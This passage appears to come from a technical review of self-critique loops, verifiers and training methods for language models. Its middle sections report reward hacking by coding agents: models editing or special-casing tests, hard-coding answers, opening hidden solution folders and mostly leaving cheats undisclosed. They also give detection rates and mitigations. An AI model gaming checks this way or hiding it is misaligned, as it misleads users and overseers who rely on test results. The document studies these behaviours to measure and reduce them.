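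Measuring the winner again reveals whether its score was due to luck, as it did with the 96 identical recipes, but it does not reveal a fixed flaw in the verifier, because the flaw produces the same wrong score every time.

### Essays that improved mainly for their judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores with human scores as 23 college application essays were repeatedly revised. The same model acted as author and judge, with a different prompt for each role. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the draft from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote the essay. Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and, across the 23 essays, 92 sequences of drafts per model.

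Three people scored each draft using the same rubric, and no one scored more than one draft from the same sequence. When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

In one published example, the first revision mostly reworded the essay, but the judge raised its score for detail from 5 to 8. The next revision added two closing sentences about the lessons of leadership, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

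Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored the essays one at a time, without the earlier dialogue, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop and not simply from using a model as judge. The inflation was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different amounts of history. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both to misread the rubric in the same way. This somewhat supports using a fresh referee, as Rethlas does for proofs, although 23 essays per setting are too few to show that the gap had disappeared.

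They contrast their result with another 2024 study, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and others. In that study, a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity, which the loop did not measure. The tweets improved on the measure they were revised for, whereas the essays did not reliably improve even on the qualities the judge was scoring.

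### Overfitting without intent

Neither study shows that a model knew it was exploiting anything. A program can also fit its tests too closely by accident, if the model fixes each reported failure separately without implementing the general behavior that the failed tests check.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, such as selecting, joining and grouping records in a database. Hidden tests combined those features, for example by using all three in one query. The written specification required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests.

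The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests under each of three search methods. The 90th percentile of this gap rose about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Further search did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

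Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label is too broad. Programs that use several features at once are harder to write, and weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if the failures were unintentional. In many of the faulty programs, the features worked separately but did not share information properly. One agent does appear to have cheated deliberately. When asked for a compiler, it produced 2,900 lines that stored answers to the test inputs. Both kinds of program mislead a user who sees only the visible tests, but they need different remedies, because telling a model not to cheat won't fix mistakes it hasn't detected.

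### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming without guessing at intent. They altered the tests for programming tasks from two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written task. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers, an altered test might require the program to report that 7 is not prime. The agents' instructions told them to prioritise the written task, so they could pass the altered tests only by violating those instructions.

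The benchmark has 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. Each has a *one-off* version, in which a single expected value is wrong, and a *conflicting* version, in which an added test contradicts another. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that behaved differently when it detected the test.

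A pass proves a violation, but it doesn't prove that the model understood it as one. In one SWE-bench task, Claude Opus 4.1 justified its change as preserving compatibility with older code, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Some of the benchmark's tasks are also faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file. Such tasks could lower the measured cheating rate, because an agent cannot pass a test file that doesn't run, or raise it, because the benchmark counts an agent that repairs the file and passes as cheating.

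### Current models

Rates of gaming among 2026 models vary widely between benchmarks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 gamed 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for gaming, the same four models did so at most 2% of the time.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task. A single figure for how often a model cheats therefore means little unless the reader knows which tasks and instructions produced it.

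Roth and colleagues also built their own test by placing a folder with the reference solution and the grading tests inside each of 89 command-line tasks. A note in the folder was meant to discourage agents from exploring it, and software recorded any access. With no further instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the solution or the tests in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. These are minimum rates of gaming, since the software could not detect other kinds of gaming. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, whereas on ImpossibleBench they had cheated more on easier ones. This may be because opening a folder takes no skill, but passing a contradictory test in a large project requires understanding the code.

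OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement between two of the company's models. Researchers placed an unauthorised shortcut beside some of the hardest problems in a cybersecurity benchmark. At maximum reasoning effort and without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempt, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that two planted shortcuts in one kind of task are weak evidence about other situations.

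Repeated revision gives models more chances to game a check, but there is only weak evidence that they tend to cheat after a long series of failures. Many cheat as soon as they see how. In Ghosh's main study, 16 of 55 cheats were already in the first program the model wrote, before it had run any tests. The number of consecutive failures distinguished cheating runs from the others no better than chance. In Roth's experiment, half of the first violations came in the first quarter of the run. On ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks only from 33% to 38%.

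### Instructions and permission to fail

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model not to game the check. Ghosh added one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions and ran it on the same 60 one-off tasks each time:

| Added sentence | Tasks gamed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
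| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

Sonnet's success on the original tasks did not change. In ImpossibleBench, stricter instructions had an even larger effect on GPT-5, cutting its cheating rate from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

The sentence that worked best for Sonnet named the exact behaviour to avoid, which a developer can do only after discovering that behaviour. Roth and colleagues also tested a general warning about unintended solutions, which doesn't require that knowledge. The warning reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 34.5% to 15.9%, and telling it not to open solution or test files reduced the rate to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning. Even when the instructions prohibited opening a folder by name, Gemini opened it in 16.3% of runs.

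An instruction can also give the model an acceptable way to fail. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help if they found an error in the task. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This option slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks, and it requires a person to respond when an agent asks for help.

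Asking for a report takes even less effort. In Ghosh's main study, when the model had to write a final report, it admitted cheating in all 55 runs where it had cheated. In one report, the model wrote that its program passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had disclosed none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text. The reports suggest that the models knew what they had done, but asking for a report does not guarantee honesty in general, since Smyth and colleagues found false claims in file reviews.

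### Hidden and read-only tests

A model cannot easily tailor its program to a test it cannot see. Hiding the tests reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench to almost nothing, but it also made agents worse at the original tasks because they had less information. A common compromise, used in SpecBench, is to show the model one set of tests and keep another for the final judgement, though someone must then write and maintain both sets.

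A system also should not use the final hidden tests to choose or revise its answers. If it generates 100 programs and returns the one with the best hidden-test score, it favors programs that benefit from errors in those tests, even though the model has never read them. Hidden tests also miss any requirement their writer forgot, just as Lean accepts a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

Making the tests read-only still lets the model get feedback from them and has almost no downside. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. But none of the 55 cheats in Ghosh's study left an edited test behind, so read-only tests would not have stopped any of them.

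### Several verifiers

Additional verifiers help if their errors are independent. When k verifiers have errors of the same spread as true quality, the share of their average score that reflects quality is

```
k / (k + 1)
```

This gives one half for one verifier, two thirds for two and four fifths for four. The best of 100 candidates is then worth about 1.8 with one verifier, 2.0 with two and 2.2 with four, compared with 2.5 for a perfect verifier. However, four verifiers take four times as much computation as one, and the extra three add nothing if they all make the same mistakes.

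A different kind of verifier can examine how the agent worked as well as what it produced. In Ghosh's study, a language model that read the full record caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules applied to the same record caught only 27 of the cheats. This was an easy test of the model's judgement, because the final reports disclosed the cheating and the model caught all 55 cheats from those reports alone. Older models did worse on ImpossibleBench, detecting 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. The excuse about compatibility was one of those that led them to miss cheating.

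Using several judges may still not settle whether an agent cheated. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents had to recreate existing programs, and in one experiment they had internet access but were told not to cheat. Nine model judges from three families examined each run. For the three stronger models tested, a majority of judges reported cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks, and a majority vote in these cases is not necessarily reliable.

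### Human audits

People can also review a sample of results, which is most useful for finding flaws in the check itself because the same flaw will affect many runs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a manual review early in training found tasks that rewarded unauthorised behaviour, such as guessing login details. A full audit then found that about half of the training environments for computer use either rewarded gaming or made it easy. Anthropic temporarily removed these environments from future training.

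Earlier checks had missed these problems because Anthropic had tested the environments with older models, which were not capable enough to find some of the flaws, and had not rechecked old environments after improving its tests. An audit therefore goes out of date as models improve. Anthropic later said that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

Audits can also find tasks that nobody can complete honestly. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had legitimately passed. Only 78 were still credible as unsolved tasks after the review. Fourteen had broken reference solutions, and four could be passed only by bypassing the verifier, so no amount of revision would produce a legitimate pass on those four.

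Random samples are much less useful for finding rare cheats. In one large group of coding environments, Anthropic's automated screening found that Mythos 5.1 cheated and received a reward for it in about 0.06% of training episodes. A reviewer who read 100 random episodes would have only a 6% chance of seeing a rewarded cheat, and would need to read about 5,000 for a 95% chance.

It makes more sense to examine the answers the loop selects than a random sample of candidates. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a random sample of 100 would include an exploit about 10% of the time. If the loop has generated 1,000 candidates, the single answer it selects is an exploit 63% of the time, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

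## Training models to check and revise their work

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change the model itself, whereas a loop that keeps its highest-scoring draft leaves the model unchanged. To train revision, developers have a model write several sequences for each problem, each containing an answer, a check and a revised answer, and score the results against an answer key. Training then makes the model more likely to write sequences like those that scored above average and less likely to write ones like the rest. After training, the model has to revise without the answer key, as in ordinary self-critique.

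A single score for the whole sequence doesn't show which part contributed to it. If a model answers correctly at once, writes a pointless check and repeats its answer, training reinforces the check too. Several methods developed since 2024 therefore reward the check or the revision separately.

### Corrections that teach a model to change nothing

A simpler approach is to collect successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using examples the model had generated itself. They tested the trained model on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

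| Training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with separate right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
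| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on successful corrections learns to change every first answer, so it keeps turning right answers into wrong ones. Adding examples in which a right answer stays the same can make it revise too little. If 60% of the examples leave the answer unchanged and the model cannot tell which answers are wrong, it does best on them by leaving every answer unchanged. In the fifth row of the table, revision never changed whether an answer was right.

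Another weakness of imitation is that the examples contain the old model's mistakes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting the new answers it was writing.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its current mistakes. But it can still teach the model not to revise. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward by improving a poor first answer, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

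Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In stage one, the model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore has to learn to revise. In stage two, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for progress. With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

```
reward for the second answer = r[2] + α × (r[2] - r[1])
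```

With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, and changing a right one to a wrong one earns −2. Including the first answer's reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, but two right answers earn only 2. A model could in principle earn more by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign that this happened, as first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

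SCoRe mainly reduced how often the model changed right answers to wrong ones. The harm rate fell from 30% of right answers to about 2%, while the recovery rate rose from about 10% of wrong answers to 14.5%. The formula for repeated revision gives a long-run accuracy of 24% for the original model and 86% for the trained one. The 86% figure is speculative because SCoRe trained the model for only one round of revision.

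The final score of 64.4% was 11.8 points above the original model's first answers, and better first answers account for 7.4 of those points. A model trained only to answer once scored 61.8%, so revision added 2.6 points but required generating a second answer. SCoRe did well in a fairer comparison, where both methods generated 32 answers per problem. Voting among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting after generating 16 solutions and 16 revisions raised it by 10.5.

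Revision raised the score of a SCoRe-trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 52.4% to 64.6%. These were the first substantial gains from self-critique in a model trained entirely on its own output, but both Gemini models are now very old.

### Revising only after a failed check

SCoRe always asks for a second answer. *PAG* (Policy as Generative Verifier) uses reinforcement learning to train one model to alternate between answering and checking, and the model writes a new answer only if its check finds an error. The harm and recovery rates then each depend on two steps:

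```
harm rate     = share of right answers rejected × share of those the revision spoils
recovery rate = share of wrong answers rejected × share of those the revision fixes
```

If the check rejects 10% of right answers and the revision makes half of those wrong, only 5% of right answers are lost. A checker that rejects few answers can therefore protect right answers even when the reviser is poor, but any wrong answer it accepts will stay wrong.

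*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model to check its reasoning, then to correct it. It uses preference learning, which trains the model on pairs of successful and failed reasoning to make the successful one more likely. This takes less compute than extensive reinforcement learning. Both PAG and ReVISE improve accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, but in both the model relies only on its own checks when it revises.

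Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, give the model a way to get outside feedback. It writes a program, writes tests for it, runs them and uses the results to write the next version. During training, each part earns its own reward:

- **The final program** earns more the more of the official tests it passes.
- **Each new version** earns the change in that pass rate since the previous version.
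- **Each set of tests** earns the share of its tests that a known correct program passes, plus the reward of the next version of the program.

Suppose the first program passes 40% of the official tests. The model then writes five tests, four of which are valid, and its next program passes 70% of the official tests. The model's tests receive a reward of 0.8 for validity and 0.3 for the improvement that followed. The first program receives no reward from these tests, because the model could otherwise increase its reward by writing trivial programs that are easy to test.

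ReVeal trained a 32-billion-parameter model on sequences of at most three turns, but the model kept improving when it had more turns. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 34.8% of the problems after one turn, 36.7% after three and 38.7% after 25. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to write one program solved 32.8%, fewer than ReVeal's model solved with its first program.

The share of valid tests rose from about 50% early in training to nearly 88%. The remaining 12% matter because no correct program is available to filter them out when the model is in use. Running a test shows a program's output, but the model must still work out the correct output to compare it with. If the model wrongly gives 3 as the expected median of [4, 1, 3, 2], the faulty median function will pass the test.

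### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to judge proofs

For written proofs there are no tests to run, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained the verifier too. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample as 1, 0.5 or 0, the scale that NVIDIA's judges later used. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ the verifier's, its reward was

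```
R_score = 1 - |s′ - s|
```

The formula gives full reward to a verifier that scores a bad proof 0, even if the errors it lists don't exist. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which reads the verifier's report and judges whether the errors are real and justify the score. They multiplied R_score by the meta-verifier's rating, which closed much of this loophole. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier produced those ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

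The next step was to train the generator. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find errors. They changed its reward to cover both the proof, Y, and the self-assessment, Z:

```
R   = 0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z
R_Z = R_score × R_meta
```

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_score now measures how closely the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's, and R_meta is the score for the written assessment. A response in the wrong format gets no reward. The table shows the generator's maximum reward in each case.

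| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator receives a higher reward for admitting failure than for falsely claiming success, and a far higher reward still for a correct proof. It therefore does best if it finds and repairs its errors before it answers.

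However, the formula favors claiming a perfect proof whenever success is more likely than not, provided the written assessment would earn the same rating whichever score the generator claims. Suppose the generator estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. Claiming 1 gives an expected R_score of 0.6, claiming 0.5 gives 0.5, and claiming 0 gives 0.4. The generator also learns to predict the verifier's scores, including mistaken ones.

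As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier writes several independent reports on each proof.
2. For each report that finds a fault, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no report finds a real fault, it gets 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

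This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks. OSVerify later made a similar separation between finding errors and confirming them. If every report misses an error, however, the proof gets a perfect label, and training on that label teaches the next verifier to accept the same error.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs so far and paired each with eight reports from its checks, favouring reports that had found faults. It wrote one revised proof from each pair, making 512 per round. If each revision was also checked 64 times, a round took nearly 33,000 checks. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

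Mathematicians gave the model full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. These scores come from the whole system, including a very large search, so they don't show how much the self-assessment reward contributed. Shao and colleagues also report that the model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single attempt, but they judged the proofs with their own verifier, which they had also used to train the model.

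NVIDIA's system for the 2026 Olympiad, which also won gold, dropped the self-assessment reward. Moshkov and colleagues kept most of the formula but changed the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. Self-assessment had a smaller role in their system, where repeated judgements by two models decided whether to accept a proof. The team still trained one of those models to judge proofs, with assessments making up 57% of its 414,890 training examples. Neither team reports training the same model with and without the self-assessment reward, so its value remains unclear.

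### Whether "wait, let me check" changes the answer

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and this working often includes phrases such as "wait, let me check". These passages look like a loop of checking and revising within a single response. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they change the answer. The researchers had another model read the working of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and mark every line that proposed an answer. They counted everything after the first such line as reflection.

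More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is. Most first answers were already right, and repeated confirmations of the same answer were each counted separately. Stopping the model at its first answer is a better test of reflection's value. When the researchers did this with Qwen3-8B, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. That is about a quarter more errors, and many users would pay for the extra tokens to avoid them.

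Reflection may be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions cut off after one to six proposed answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same for each cutoff. The models trained on the longest solutions scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from reflection. Using more examples in which reflection corrected a mistake made no difference. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers, by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while reflection added at most 0.3 points.

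Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, argue that such studies look for checking in the wrong place. A model may miscalculate a product and correct it on the next line, long before it proposes an answer. Kang's method counts that correction as part of the first answer. In 1,260 reasoning traces, local checks like this one averaged 19.1 per trace, compared with 6.1 for checks of a whole answer. When a local check changed a step, the new version was more likely to be right and more likely to lead to the right final answer. This is good evidence that models correct themselves as they work, although the researchers did not remove the local checks to measure how much accuracy would fall.

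Other studies support Kang's narrower finding about checks made after an answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), such checks corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. *FoE* (2026) reports that one Qwen model reflected 62.5% less often in its last solution to a problem than in its first.

The word "wait" is poor evidence of checking. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from starting models that almost never used the word. Their accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, though some started low because the prompt format didn't suit them. In 17 of the 18, "wait" still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens, and phrases such as "let me check" did not replace it. Of 14 models trained to imitate other models' reasoning, 13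 did start using the word. Models mostly copy it from their training text, so its frequency is a poor measure of how well they reason.

Agents that can run commands check their work but don't always benefit from it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks. They checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, and when a check reported an error, it was right 92.7% of the time. But many errors went unnoticed, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they correctly detected. The best agent repaired 75.7% and the worst 23.7%.

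### Training on a model's own verdicts

All the reinforcement learning methods above need right answers, reference programs or expert scores at some point in training. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model can improve without any of these. They used puzzles in which the solver must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Adding characters makes a puzzle harder.

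Gemma 3 models of three sizes were trained on puzzles with two or three people, then tested on puzzles with up to eight. During training, each model wrote a solution, judged it and revised it. Whenever the model judged a draft wrong and its revision right, the pair became a training example for preference learning. The last column shows the results when the answer key, rather than the model's own judgment, was used to sort the answers.

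| Parameters | People in the puzzle | Before training | Trained on own revisions | Trained with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | All sizes | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 2–3 | 62.0% | 75.8% | 78.4% |
| | 4–5 | 31.0% | 46.4% | 52.7% |
| | 6–8 | 10.3% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| | All sizes | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 2–3 | 77.7% | 84.8% | 86.8% |
| | 4–5 | 51.9% | 58.7% | 60.3% |
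| | 6–8 | 24.4% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| | All sizes | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained nothing, partly because it often turned right solutions into wrong ones. The 4-billion-parameter model achieved 72% of the improvement that the answer key made possible, and the 12-billion-parameter model achieved 87%. (Qi and colleagues report 98.5% for the larger model, but they compare final accuracy, which includes what the model could already do.) The gains extended to harder puzzles than those in training, but in percentage points they were about half as large for puzzles with six to eight people as for those with two or three.

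Repeating the process did not close the gap. In a simpler version without revision, one round took the 4-billion-parameter model to 40.7%. A second round in which the model judged itself brought it to 43.3% at best, while a second round with the answer key brought it to 53.2%.

The simpler version also helped much less with ordinary mathematics. The same model's score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH problems and did not improve on school word problems. The training questions in this case included proofs and open scientific questions, which are harder for a model to judge than the island puzzles.

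Self-judged training also barely changed the chance that at least one of 32 answers would be right. The model became more likely to give answers it could already find, but it did not solve many new problems. ReVeal, which had reference programs during training, solved more problems than its starting model even when each had 128 attempts. However, the comparison gave ReVeal an advantage, because each of its attempts could include up to ten turns of writing and testing.

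### Networks that revise internally

Some small networks revise their answers without writing any text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters, solves ARC puzzles by predicting the output grid, feeding its result back in and predicting again. A learned signal determines when it stops. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses the same idea with an even smaller network. Neither model tests its prediction against anything outside the network.

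HRM's designers credited its success to two linked modules, a slow planner and a fast worker. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* measured HRM's score at 32% on hidden puzzles from the first ARC-AGI set, then tested the effect of changing one part of the system at a time. An ordinary network of the same size came within about five points of HRM, so the two modules contributed little. Revising answers in a loop contributed much more. Allowing one revision raised the score on public puzzles by 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled the score.

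Most of that benefit came from revising during training. When limited to a single pass at answer time, so that neither could revise its answer, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass. Further passes at answer time added less. The network had also trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it was tested on, and it cannot attempt a puzzle it has not trained on, so these results may not carry over to language models.

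## Whether the loops work on tasks without a decisive check

Most of the large gains so far came from tasks where a program could determine whether an answer was right. No program can do that for a legal essay, a short story or a research plan, and experts may disagree about whether one is good. Three questions matter for such open-ended tasks: whether checking and revising an answer improves it, whether training on checkable tasks also makes a model better at open-ended ones, and whether people can turn an open-ended task into one that a program or a model scores reliably.

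A model trained with a good scoring method could learn to write better and still gain nothing from rereading its drafts.

### Revising essays and legal answers

About 10% of the requests in one collection of real ChatGPT conversations are for some kind of revision. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 34 models handle such requests, using 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Of these problems, 32% are in mathematics, 19% in the humanities and social sciences, and 14% in law. Some are essay questions from South Korean universities and the California bar exam.

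Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions about what a good answer contains. GPT-4.1 marks each item, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the items and considered 96.1% appropriate. After its first answer, each model could revise up to four times, either with no guidance or with a list of the items it had missed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

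| Model | First answer | Revised without guidance | Revised with a list of missed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points without guidance. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item, and for the best models this strict rule should magnify small improvements. If an answer has an 88% chance of satisfying each of ten independent items, it satisfies all ten about 28% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% would lift the pass rate to about 35%. A gain of two points therefore means that revision changed very little.

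The last column resembles a loop with an answer key, since the same checklist supplies both the feedback and the final mark. The researchers also used reference answers to write most of the checklists, so a missed item may give away part of the answer. In a more informative experiment, they gave the models the whole checklist without marking which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B 48.2%. Both models could evidently compare an answer with a list of requirements and repair it. They did badly without the list because they couldn't identify the graders' requirements. When the researchers revealed only half the items, models fixed those and made little progress on the rest.

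A user who knows the requirements could also put them in the original request. Huang and colleagues found that this worked better than revision on one of Self-Refine's writing tasks. Lee's team provided the checklist only after the first answer, so their experiment doesn't show whether revision helps when the original request already includes all the requirements.

Law was a partial exception. Without guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while GPT-5 did poorly in law and better in mathematics. There were about 140 law problems, so 7.8 points is roughly 11 answers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The evidence on polishing prose is no firmer because it comes mostly from model judges. When college essays were revised repeatedly, human ratings showed less improvement than the model judge's scores did.

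### What training on one kind of task does for the other

Developers usually train models on mathematics using a program that checks the final answer. For conversation, they use a *reward model*, a second model that has learned from people's preferences to score whole responses. The two methods differ in both the questions and the source of the score, which Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 questions.

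MATH500 contains competition math problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of open-ended requests, scored by how often a judge model picks the tested model's answer over a comparison model's. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training questions | Source of the score | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
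| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several subjects | Answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The model trained on conversation was given no correct answers, but it performed nearly as well as the one trained on mathematics with an answer checker. It scored lower on the AIME competitions (11.7% against 14.3%) and on the programming benchmark MBPP (56.4% against 61.1%).

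Mathematics training improved conversation much less than conversation training improved mathematics. Its gains in conversation were also much smaller than those from conversation training, and more questions did not help. General-Reasoner-4B, which trained with an answer checker on 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. An answer checker gives a clear explanation and a muddled one the same score if they end in the same number, so its scores don't reward clarity.

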